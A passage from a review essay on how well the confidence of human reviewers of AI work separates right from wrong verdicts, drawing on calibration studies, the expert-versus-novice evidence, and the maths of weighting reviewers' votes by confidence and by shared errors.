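The reversal is clear for geography, where a gamma of −0.28 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.36, excluding ties. For the lines, the gamma of −0.13 could be due to chance. Students didn't seem to notice in either experiment that some items were misleading. They answered about a third of the misleading items correctly, but their average confidence on those items was 72% for the lines and 80% for geography.

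Taking the more confident partner's answer raised accuracy by about three points on the ordinary items and lowered it by about three points on the misleading ones. Both effects are small but statistically significant. Across all items, the more confident partner was right on 61.8% and the less confident one on 60.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Since the gain and the loss are about equal, the rule should neither help nor hurt overall when roughly half of the items are misleading. Koriat chose items to include a large share of misleading ones, but considers such items relatively rare in most domains. In an earlier simulation with more typical questions, the same rule was more accurate than the better member of each pair.

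Discussing the misleading geography items with a partner lowered students' accuracy from 34% to 21% when they answered jointly. When they later answered alone again, they were right on 26% of these items, but their average confidence had risen from 80% to 85%. The group discussions in Carro and colleagues' debate experiments also raised confidence without raising accuracy.

Neither of these tasks gave students an easy way to prove an answer to a partner. Koriat contrasts them with reasoning problems whose solutions can be demonstrated. Trouche and colleagues found in 2014 that people working on such problems in groups tended to adopt the right answer even when a less confident member proposed it. A good argument can apparently persuade people more than confidence does, if they can follow it.

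### Faults that look right

Applying the model to reviewers of AI work is an inference, since judging lines and maps is very different from checking code. Still, some AI faults seem likely to behave like the statement about Lima. If the code is tidy, the checks pass and the comment sounds sensible, nearly everything a reviewer thinks of favors accepting the code. One assertion in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment fits this description, since only 10% of the programmers who saw it rejected it. The model predicts that the programmers who accepted it were more confident than those who didn't.

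The near-equal averages in that experiment don't show whether this happened. Confidence may have been uninformative. It may also have been higher for correct judgments on ordinary assertions and for wrong judgments on misleading ones, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out, as they did when Koriat combined both kinds of item.

The two possibilities have different consequences for rechecking. If the company rechecks every three-to-two verdict from the reviewers who draw five considerations, it will recheck 44% of all their verdicts. On answers where most considerations point the right way, these rechecks will cover 81% of the errors. On misleading answers, they will cover only 37% of the errors, fewer than if the company had rechecked 44% of verdicts at random. Confidence could therefore be useful on average while directing rechecks away from the faults that fool the most people.

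Recalibration wouldn't solve this, because the pipeline can't identify the misleading answers, and reviewers probably can't either. Koriat mentions ongoing research in which people couldn't pick out the misleading questions even after being warned that some were present.

The inference is weaker where a reviewer can settle the question with a test. A programmer who finds an input that breaks the code has shown that the code is faulty, which should outweigh any number of vague reasons to accept it. The model fits best where reviewers rely on an overall impression, as they may when an answer is long or they have little time.

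### What the AI's explanation does to confidence

An AI's explanation gives the reviewer reasons to accept its answer. If confidence depends on how far the reviewer's reasons agree, as the self-consistency model holds, a longer explanation should raise confidence even when the answer is wrong. An experiment on explanation length fits this prediction, although it wasn't designed to test that model.

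In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models. For each of 40 questions, participants estimated the probability that the model's answer was right, which is close to a reviewer's job. The models were right on between 50% and 63% of the questions because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about.

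With the models' ordinary explanations, participants distinguished the models' correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.59 or 0.60, depending on the model. The models' internal confidence reached between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. These figures don't measure whether participants knew when they themselves were mistaken.

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no real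 difference between the two.

The wording of an explanation can carry useful information, however. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal confidence, then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence. In those cases, participants were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This improvement came from the model's knowledge of its own uncertainty, not from better checking. Where participants also answered the questions themselves, their answers became no more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's awareness of what they knew. Koch suggests that explanations help when they let people see where the model's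 reasoning differs from their own.

Explanations can also draw people toward an AI's mistakes. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants labelled news items, saw an AI's labels and explanations, and could then revise. Their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, while their overall agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 50%. Agreement rose from 68% to 76% where the AI's label matched the reference, but fell from 26% to 18% where the AI's label was entirely different.

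Before seeing any AI output, participants already did much worse on the items the AI got wrong (26%) than on those it got right (68%). If people and AI systems tend to err on the same items, AI errors will often fall on misleading items, where the self-consistency model predicts that people are more confident when they are wrong. One experiment with news labels is weak evidence of such a tendency, especially since those labels can be a matter of opinion.

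*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation. Participants answered alone, then saw the prediction, then the explanation. Average confidence was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the prediction and 3.81 after the explanation, but the explanation brought no further gain in accuracy. Participants who were more confident at the start were less willing to switch to a conflicting AI answer. Their odds of switching were about 42% lower for each extra point of confidence, which helps only if the confident participants were right.

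### When people work through an AI

AI help can also make people overestimate how well they have done. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people attempted 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT on each one. They solved 13.0 on average, compared with 9.5 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI.

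These participants believed that they had solved 16.5 problems and would have solved 11.6 without help. They therefore credited ChatGPT with a gain of about 4.9 problems, but a comparison with the earlier sample suggests about 3.5. They also thought that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7, but it averaged 13.7. Much of their overconfidence may therefore have been misplaced trust in the AI. A second study of 452 people found the same pattern. It had its own group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-assessment.

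Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, averaging 82.5 when they were right and 77.0 when they were wrong. The average AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, and for 36 of the 246 people confidence did no better than chance. Fernandes and colleagues compared the average with chance, not with the AUROC of people working alone, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and overestimated their scores by more, although these correlations were weak, and their AUROC was no higher.

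AI help doesn't always raise confidence. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with and without AI support. Their average confidence was 16.60 alone, 16.36 with an AI and 16.46 when the AI also gave explanations about fairness. These differences were not statistically significant. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which people became less confident when they thought their partner was a machine, even though the researchers had told them it was only as good as a human. The researchers speculate that participants assumed the machine was better anyway. The effect may therefore depend on whether people treat the AI's ability as their own or compare themselves with it.

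### When reviewers see another AI's confidence

Reviewers have to see the output they are checking, so a company can change how the AI presents it but can't remove its influence. If a second AI judges the same output, though, the pipeline can hide that AI's verdict and confidence until the reviewer has answered.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested what happens when people repeatedly see an AI's confidence. They asked 270 people to use details such as age, occupation and education to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. In the middle round, participants gave their own answer and confidence on each question before seeing the AI's.

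Even so, participants' average confidence moved toward the AI's. The gap between the two shrank by 0.42 standard deviations in the middle round, and in the final round, with the AI gone, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Participants answered each question before seeing the AI's view of it, so seeing how sure the AI was on earlier questions seems to have been enough to cause the shift. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

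Participants were right about 64% of the time throughout, so most had no good reason to become more confident. In the middle round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward the AI's confidence meant worse calibration. Some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which suggests that the change wasn't simply a general boost in confidence from having help. But no comparison group answered all 120 questions alone, so practice may explain part of the change.

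The damage to resolution is harder to judge, because Li and colleagues analyzed each person's average confidence, not how confidence varied between right and wrong answers. If a reviewer's ratings all rise by the same amount, recalibration on newer items can correct them. In the first round, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but in the next two rounds the correlation fell to 0.06 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. A pipeline that compares raw confidence across reviewers would therefore lose the little information it had about which reviewers were more accurate.

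Asking reviewers for their confidence after they have seen the AI's is even worse. Ninety of the participants gave a final answer after learning the AI's prediction. On average, their confidence was 7.9 points away from the AI's average for their first answers, but only 3.0 points away for their final ones. A pipeline that combined this final confidence with the AI's would count the AI's confidence twice to some extent.

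It therefore makes sense to record each reviewer's verdict and confidence rating before showing them anything from an AI judge. If the pipeline relies on the level of a reviewer's confidence, it is safer never to show that reviewer the AI's confidence. Where that isn't practical, the company should recalibrate reviewers' confidence ratings whenever it changes the AI they see.

### Can reviewers learn better confidence?

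In Li and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence drifted less toward the AI's when they were immediately told whether they were right. The gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.32 standard deviations with feedback, compared with 0.53 without it. By the final round, the remaining change in the feedback group was no longer statistically significant. But limiting the AI's influence is easier than correcting the overconfidence people already have. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier studies in which neither right-or-wrong feedback nor scoring rules that reward honest probabilities improved calibration. Most training programs have instead combined expert teaching with personal feedback, which often requires 100 or more judgments per person to measure the errors that need correcting.

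*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested three shorter methods: asking people to consider why their answer might be wrong, having them treat each prediction as a bet, and telling them how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The first and third brought confidence closer to accuracy, though people found the first more demanding and liked it less. In a follow-up study with an AI adviser, better-calibrated participants rejected less of its correct advice and performed better overall, but they accepted just as much of its wrong advice, which is the error that matters most in oversight. The paper measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which can improve even when confidence is no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

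In the training experiment with images of blood cells, participants were far too certain before practice, and only practice with an overly cautious AI improved their calibration. When they initially gave a 90% chance that a cell was a blast, the fitted calibration curve put the true chance at roughly two in three. After practice with the cautious AI, the true chance for the same estimate was about 77%. The corrected probabilities probably didn't help because the AI was so accurate that most of them were close to 0% or 100%, so novices who were already too certain saw no examples of appropriate doubt.

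In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, the resolution scores gave little sign that these participants had learned which cells deserved more doubt, and a further analysis supports this. The researchers recalibrated each group's judgments from before and after practice, then compared the two sets. Recalibrating removes any general shift toward caution, so any remaining improvement would have to come from being more certain about the right cells. The recalibrated judgments became slightly more informative after practice, but the improvement was about as large in the group that had seen only the AI's classifications, with no probabilities to learn from. This comparison was exploratory and relied on graphs.

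Such training would add little to a pipeline that already recalibrates reviewers' stated confidence, because it teaches them a correction that the company can apply afterwards. It could still help where reviewers act on their own confidence, such as when deciding whether to keep checking. How long the benefit lasts is unknown, because participants took the final test in the same session as the training.

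## Is an expert's confidence more useful than a novice's?

Training reviewers to give better confidence ratings takes effort, and the gains are uncertain. A company could instead hire subject experts. It would expect them to make fewer mistakes, and it might also hope that they know when they are likely to be wrong, so that it could recheck only the verdicts they doubt. The evidence on whether experts know this is limited and mixed.

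### More accurate, more confident, no better at flagging errors

Three claims about experts need separate evidence: that they are right more often than novices, that they are more confident, and that their confidence is no better than a novice's, or is worse, at separating their right verdicts from their wrong ones. Together these might be called a domain expertise paradox, though the term isn't established. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the similar phrase "paradox of expertise" for a different finding. In its experiment, 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students correctly, with advice from GPT-4. Experienced tutors often overrode the AI when it was right, while people who had never tutored followed its advice more consistently and became more accurate.

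All three claims can be true at once if an expert's confidence hardly varies. Suppose Reviewer D, a novice in a subject, reviews 100 answers. D says 55% on 40 of them and gets 20 right, then says 80% on the other 60 and gets 45 right. Years later, D reviews 100 similar answers. D has since learned the material that caused the doubt, so no longer makes those 20 errors. D still makes the other 15, because D never suspected them and had no reason to look into them. D now says 95% on 80 answers, with 12 errors, and 90% on the other 20, with 3 errors.

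| | D as a novice | D as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 85% |
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 94% |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Errors found by rechecking the 20 least confident verdicts | 10 of 35 | 3 of 15 |
| Errors found by rechecking 20 verdicts at random | 7 of 35 | 3 of 15 |

Experience has made D a much better reviewer, but it has also made D's confidence useless for choosing what to recheck. As with Reviewers A and B, the company should still prefer the more accurate reviewer, because after 20 rechecks the expert's batch has 88 correct verdicts and the novice's has 75.

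The result in this example depends on which errors experience removes. If D had instead stopped making the 15 unsuspected errors and stayed unsure about the 40 hard answers, accuracy would have risen to 80% and AUROC to about 0.88. So expertise could improve resolution or destroy it, and we would need data to know which is more common.

### Journal editors and junior researchers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, compared 48 experts with 174 juniors on the same task, though neither group checked AI outputs. The experts were editors and editorial board members of management journals, and the juniors were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and early-career academics. The researchers reduced each of 120 recent management articles to a short pitch, with the methods, results, authors and journal removed. Participants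 rated the quality of each idea on a four-level scale and their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers sorted the journals into four tiers by prestige, and a quality rating counted as right if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the article. Random guessing would therefore be right 25% of the time.

| | Experts | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 384 | 2,530 |
| Average individual accuracy | 36.2% | 31.7% |
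| Average confidence | 3.50 | 3.46 |
| Average confidence when right | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Correlation of confidence with correctness | 0.056 (*p* = 0.273) | 0.095 (*p* < 0.001) |

The experts were somewhat more accurate and about equally confident, so the second claim gets almost no support here. Confidence had a statistically significant link with correctness among the juniors and not among the experts, but this contrast comes mostly from the number of ratings, so it adds little support for the third claim. With only 384 ratings, the juniors' correlation of 0.095 would also have missed the usual 0.05 threshold, with a *p*-value of about 0.06.

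A rough 95% interval for the experts' correlation runs from −0.04 to 0.16, which includes the juniors' value. The true interval is probably wider, because each expert supplied about eight ratings and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. The experts' confidence could therefore have been uninformative, or somewhat more informative than the juniors'. The study does show that neither group's confidence was very useful, since the correlations correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.53 for the experts and 0.56 for the juniors.

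The task may be partly to blame. A journal's prestige is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, and the experts agreed with each other's ratings barely more often than chance. Still, the pitches contained information that could have supported better-founded confidence. Gong and colleagues trained AI models on the tiers of earlier articles, and these models were right on 55% to 59% of the management pitches. Their confidence was also higher when they were right, although the difference was smaller in management than in the other seven fields tested. Someone checking AI-written code can often run it, so their verdict and confidence have a firmer basis than those of an editor reading a pitch.

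### Experience with and without feedback

Older research on experts suggests that feedback matters more than experience for calibration. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reviews studies in which experts were very well calibrated in some occupations and very poorly calibrated in others. It stresses the importance of often and systematically comparing many predictions with their outcomes. Blackjack dealers see a huge number of hands but have no need to analyze the results, and one of the studies found them no better calibrated about blackjack than lay people. The review predicts that spreadsheet developers are also poorly calibrated, because they rarely test their finished work and so seldom discover their errors.

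Reviewers of AI work could easily end up in the spreadsheet developers' position, because they may never hear whether their verdicts were right. They could work for ten years and get very little feedback. A radiologist or engineer who joins the pipeline may arrive well calibrated from a job with better feedback, but that calibration was learned on the old job's cases.

Measured ability on the task itself is a more promising sign. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) grouped participants into three levels of ability at the experiment's task and found less overconfidence among the more able. However, *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) analyzed surveys of scientific knowledge in 34 countries, treating fewer "don't know" answers as a sign of greater confidence, and found that confidence grew faster than knowledge in every country. The two results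 are compatible if overconfidence is worst among people who know a little. In that case, overconfidence would be a greater concern with briefly trained reviewers than with specialists. Both results concern calibration, which a company can correct by recalibrating reviewers' stated confidence.

*When confidence and competence collide* (2017) bears more directly on resolution. Players of an online game guessed a location and rated their confidence with a slider. Among guesses that landed on the wrong continent, confidence was not correlated with distance from the true location (a correlation of −0.006). The correlation was significant in every group of better guesses. This may be because people need some knowledge of a place to tell a good guess from a bad one, and it gives a reason to expect experts' confidence to be more informative. But the guesses were grouped by their accuracy, not by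 the player's skill, so an excellent player's worst guess would fall into the same group as a beginner's.

### Quiz players with AI teammates

A study of experienced quiz players provides evidence on both sides. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organized 24 matches of quiz bowl, an academic trivia game, between teams that combined people with AI systems. The 23 players had competed for about three years on average. On one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer by themselves, then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of two AI teammates before choosing a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

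The players didn't state their confidence themselves; a member of the research team who knew such tournaments judged it from recordings. Gor and colleagues report that stronger players were better calibrated, with a gap of 8% compared with 22% for weaker players, but they mention these figures only in passing and don't define the gap. If the gap is the difference between average confidence and accuracy, the result concerns calibration and doesn't show whether stronger players' confidence had better resolution, meaning that it better separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

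The study's other counts suggest that the players' confidence had high resolution. They seemed confident about 632 of 666 correct first answers (95%), but only 178 of 998 wrong first answers that an AI teammate could have corrected (18%). These counts add up to more than the 1,440 decisions the study reports, so only the broad pattern is safe to use. The "unsure" cases also appear to include questions on which the players had no answer at all. If they had been forced to choose, as a reviewer is between "correct" and "faulty", some of those easily recognized failures would have become hesitant guesses that happened to be right. Even so, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far more clearly than in any of the code review experiments, which suggests that people can judge fairly well what they don't know when the task is to recall a fact.

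Players' confidence was a problem when they were wrong, particularly when an AI shared their error. If neither AI teammate backed a wrong first answer and at least one offered the right one, the players kept their own answer only 2.0% of the time. If one AI backed the wrong answer and the other offered the right one, they kept it in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). Those 20 included 17 of the 21 cases where they had seemed confident and 3 of the 10 where they had seemed unsure. The version published at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics covers the same matches and players, but in it Gor and colleagues report 60.7% instead of 64.5%.

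Gor and colleagues write that high-skill teams were especially prone to this, because "expertise breeds overconfidence in initial judgments". They may be right, but 31 cases shared among nine teams are weak evidence about differences in skill. Across all the questions, some strong teams took too little of the AI's good advice and some weak teams took too much of its bad advice, while teams in the middle struck the best balance.

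A player can be both well calibrated and stubborn. Someone whose confident answers are nearly always right has good reason to stick with them, and will then also stick with the few that are wrong. It is more worrying for a pipeline when a reviewer makes the same mistake as an AI, because the reviewer may treat the AI's answer as independent support when the same misleading feature of the question may have caused both errors.

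Experts don't always resist an AI's errors, either. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or AI. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash University's *AI blind spot*. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as coming from AI rather than a person. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. How able and responsible the experts thought the algorithm was accounted for more than half of the effect with harsh scores. Whether experts override an AI too often or too rarely therefore seems to depend on what they think of it, so a company can't assume that hiring experts will push errors in one direction.

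### Confidence carried into a neighbouring subject

An expert who is well calibrated in one subject may not be in another. Mars (2026) argues in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* that this happens most easily when the new problem resembles the old one. Experts learn to recognize patterns quickly and are right to trust that recognition, but surface features such as shared vocabulary can trigger it even when the underlying causes differ. For example, "transmission" means one thing to a specialist in infectious diseases and another to a financial analyst who studies how a crisis spreads.

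According to Mars, a false match feels the same to an expert as a true one, so the expert has no doubt to prompt a slower check. If they do stop to think, they use the concepts of their own field, which may only produce a better justification for the mistake. A novice finds the problem unfamiliar and proceeds more carefully. Mars expects the effect to be strongest where the two fields share vocabulary, where other people want an immediate judgment, and where feedback comes late or not at all. Reviewers of AI work will often face all three conditions.

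If the argument is right, experts from the neighbouring field should do worse than people with no relevant training on problems that look familiar but work differently. This testable prediction is much stronger than the claim that expertise fails to transfer. Mars presents no new data for the prediction, and its support comes from older research and a case study.

Laboratory studies of analogy show that people tend to recall earlier problems by their surface features, and other studies have found cases where earlier training made people worse at a new task. These findings support parts of the mechanism, but they don't test whether professionals carry their confidence into new fields. Mars also cites Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasters, whose predictions were only slightly better than chance and whose most prominent members did worse than the others. But prominence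 isn't the same as working outside one's field, and forecasting is very hard for everyone. The case study concerns physicists and mathematicians who built financial models before the 2008 crisis. It is a plausible example of misplaced confidence, but it has no comparison group of novices who built models for the same banks, and finance specialists used the models too.

Even the weaker version of the argument matters for oversight. Suppose a company finds that a security engineer is right 90% of the time when reporting 95% confidence in reviews of answers about web security. It then has the engineer review AI-written answers about medical software and still converts each "95%" to 90%. If the engineer feels just as sure but is right on only 60% of the new answers, the old correction makes unreliable verdicts look well tested. Because the engineer's stated confidence hasn't changed, the company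 can't detect the problem from the ratings and would need to measure the engineer's accuracy on medical software.

### Can people say whether they are experts?

The available evidence gives little reason to rely on reviewers' ratings of their own expertise to catch such a mismatch. In Gong and colleagues' study, editors rated their familiarity with each pitch's topic from 1 to 5. The correlation between familiarity and being right was 0.013, even weaker than the one for confidence. Career stage didn't predict accuracy either. Gong and colleagues cite earlier research on journal reviewing in which experience and publication record also failed to identify good reviewers.

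These correlations come only from editors and board members, which limits what they can show. Small differences in familiarity may not matter among people who all know a field well, even if knowing nothing about it would. A cryptographer who ticks "extremely familiar" may therefore be no more accurate than one who ticks "fairly familiar", but a company shouldn't infer that it could replace its cryptographers with volunteers.

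In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), neither debate judges' stated confidence nor any of four self-reported measures of their expertise was associated with accuracy. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT users who reported more knowledge of AI were more confident but did not have a higher AUROC. This fits the second and third claims of the paradox, though knowing about AI isn't the same as being good at logic problems.

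Changes in self-assessment are also hard to interpret. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants whose self-assessment rose between two batches of tasks tended to do worse on the second batch and to rely on an AI less appropriately. Luck could explain some of this. A person who does unusually well on the first batch is more likely to have underestimated their score, and is also likely to do worse on the second.

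Length of service is more objective than stated confidence, but it may be no better a guide to whether a reviewer is right. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) found that new and experienced bookkeepers' corrections to an AI's work held up about equally well.

### When should expertise change a reviewer's weight?

An expert's vote should count for more when the expert is more accurate on the kind of item under review. If reviewers make errors independently, and correct and faulty answers are equally common, the best weight for a reviewer with accuracy *a* is log(*a*/(1 − *a*)). Using natural logarithms, a novice who is right 65% of the time gets a weight of 0.62, and an expert who is right 85% of the time gets 1.73. The expert outvotes two such novices but not three.

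Stated confidence can change that result, and in this example the novices' confidence is the useful part. Suppose the expert says an answer is correct, with 95% confidence, and two novices say it is faulty, each with 80% confidence. The same formula can use stated or recalibrated confidence in place of overall accuracy:

| Basis for the weights | Expert's weight | Two novices' combined weight | Winner |
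|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (85% and 65%) | 1.73 | 1.24 | Expert |
| Confidence as stated (95% and 80%) | 2.94 | 2.77 | Expert |
| Recalibrated confidence (85% and 75%) | 1.73 | 2.20 | Novices |

The last row is the best guide, and the novices would be right in about 61% of such disagreements. If both novices had said 55%, recalibration would have lowered that to 50%, and their votes would have had no effect. The expert's confidence never changes the outcome, because it recalibrates to 85% whatever the expert says. In practice, novices often share the same misconceptions, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

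Credentials are most useful before a reviewer has a record. Suppose a company's earlier experts were right 85% of the time on average, and a new expert gets 6 of the first 10 items with known answers right. Ten items are too few to judge the newcomer on alone, so the company could treat the credentials as 20 earlier verdicts, 17 of them right, which gives an estimate of 23 out of 30, or 77%. The more alike the company's experts are in accuracy, the more imaginary verdicts the credentials should count for, because the experts' average is then a better guide to a newcomer's accuracy. The credentials matter less with each new result, and hardly matter after a few hundred.

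The record also has to match the subject. When the security engineer moves to medical software, the company should start a new record, using the average for earlier reviewers who made a similar move as a starting point if it has one. Until the new record exists, the company should be as ready to recheck the engineer's very confident verdicts as the hesitant ones.

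## Does weighting votes by confidence beat counting them equally?

Confidence weighting beat equal votes in most experiments that tried both. The gain was usually a few percentage points, and it shrank as more people judged each item. The maximum-confidence rule, which keeps only the most confident person's verdict, helps pairs but has done worse than equal votes in larger groups. The right weight for a confident verdict depends on how often such verdicts are correct.

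### The best weight for a vote

Suppose three reviewers read the same AI answer. One says it is faulty, and her verdicts at that level of confidence are right 90% of the time. The other two say it is correct, and theirs are right 60% of the time. Assume for now that half of all answers are faulty and that the reviewers err independently, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

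Either the first reviewer is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, or she is wrong and they are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The first case is four times as likely as the second, so she has an 80% chance of being right, even though both colleagues disagree with her.

The same reasoning works for any number of reviewers. If *p* is the chance that a verdict is right, the verdict multiplies the odds in favor of its side by *p*/(1 − *p*). That is 9 for the first reviewer and 1.5 for each of the others. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each vote the same log-odds weight as in the example of the expert and the two novices:

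log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The first reviewer's weight is 2.20, and the other two reviewers' weights add up to 0.81. The side with the larger total wins, and the gap between the totals is the natural logarithm of the odds that this side is right. Here the gap is 1.39, which gives odds of four to one.

Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), who showed that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. This is because, for any set of votes, the rule picks the likelier of the two possible answers. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) adds that the probabilities from the best such vote are perfectly calibrated, so a pipeline could use them to decide which group verdicts to recheck.

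The gain from weighting can be large. If three reviewers always reported these levels, equal votes would be right 79% of the time and weighted votes 90%, because the first reviewer would outweigh the other two whenever they disagreed with her.

But the rule needs the true *p*, not the stated one. If her "90%" verdicts are right less than 69% of the time, the other two should outvote her when they both disagree with her, because their combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 correspond to a 69% chance of being right. If those verdicts are right only 60% of the time, following her gives 60% accuracy, while equal votes give 65%.

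Errors in *p* distort the weight most near the top of the scale, where people tend to be overconfident. Raising *p* from 60% to 64% increases the weight from 0.41 to 0.58, but raising it from 95% to 99% increases it from 2.94 to 4.60. In the debate experiments by Michael and colleagues, judgments with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, so their weight should have been about 2, but their stated confidence would have made it at least 2.94.

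A reviewer who says 100% gets an infinite weight and outvotes any number of colleagues. This may happen often. *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores* (Oyama, Baba and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research in which more than 60% of confidence ratings were either 0% or 100%. A company that uses stated confidence directly should at least cap it, and recalibrating it first would be better.

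The assumption that half of the answers are faulty is easy to relax. If 80% of the answers are correct, the "correct" side starts with an extra log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which makes the two sides in the example equal at 2.20. This adjustment assumes that each reviewer is equally accurate on correct and faulty answers. It also assumes that reviewers don't already allow for the base rate when they state their confidence. If they do, the pipeline counts the base rate more than once. Berend and Kontorovich consider only the independence assumption truly restrictive, since the share of faulty answers is easy to estimate from data.

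### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers of one AI answer all read the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one reviewer says "faulty" and is right 95% of the time, while three say "correct" and are each right 75% of the time. The weights are 2.94 against 3.30, so the three win, with a 59% chance of being right. Now suppose the three always give the same verdict, perhaps because they trust the same misleading cues. Their agreement then provides no more evidence than one vote. The weights become 2.94 against 1.10, so the single reviewer wins, with an 86% chance of being right.

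Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. A misleading answer that persuades several reviewers may also make them all confident, and the rule will then add up several large weights for the same mistake.

In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that a weighted vote that treats AI judges' errors as independent can keep giving wrong answers however many judges there are, even if each judge is better than chance. This can happen when judges sometimes make the same error together, because the vote counts their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

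Their alternative adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two tend to agree. If judges agree equally strongly on both kinds of item, such as toxic and harmless comments, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights corrected for that agreement. If they agree more on one kind than the other, their agreement is evidence of which kind an item is, and a simple weighted vote can't use it.

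In tests of the methods, six language models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, assuming independence | Allowing for shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Weighting votes by each judge's estimated error rates added one to three points, and allowing for shared errors added another seven or eight. This doesn't test confidence weighting, because the weights didn't come from stated confidence. But it suggests that a pipeline may gain more from learning which judges make the same errors than from fine-tuning their weights.

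Six judges make 15 pairs, and the method learned their patterns from 1,000 to 3,000 items that all six had judged. Few companies would have that much overlapping work from the same human reviewers, but they could still run a rougher check on items with known answers. Two reviewers who are each wrong on 25% of items should both be wrong on about 6% if their errors are independent. If they are both wrong on 15%, their agreement should count for much less than it does in the formula.

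### Taking the surest person's verdict

With two reviewers, the maximum-confidence rule and log-odds weighting always pick the same verdict, because the more confident reviewer has the larger weight. With three reviewers, the two rules can differ. If one reviewer is right 80% of the time and two opposing reviewers are each right 75% of the time, the first has a weight of 1.39 and the other two have a combined weight of 2.20, so log-odds weighting picks their verdict. The maximum-confidence rule follows the first reviewer, who is right in only 31% of such disagreements.

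Koriat's *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012) tested the rule on pairs of people who never met. Thirty-eight participants judged which of two brief displays contained an odd item and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat matched them into 19 pairs by accuracy, rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread, and took the more confident person's answer on each trial. The rescaling was meant to keep habitually confident people from dominating, though the raw ratings gave the same pattern.

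Within each pair of people, the more confident answer was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member's answers and 67.0% for the other's. Choosing the more confident answer beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. Equal votes can't settle a disagreement between two people, so the fair comparison is a coin flip, which would match the pair's average accuracy of 67.4%. Using confidence therefore gained about 2.5 percentage points. A second experiment, on the areas and populations of European countries, also favored using confidence.

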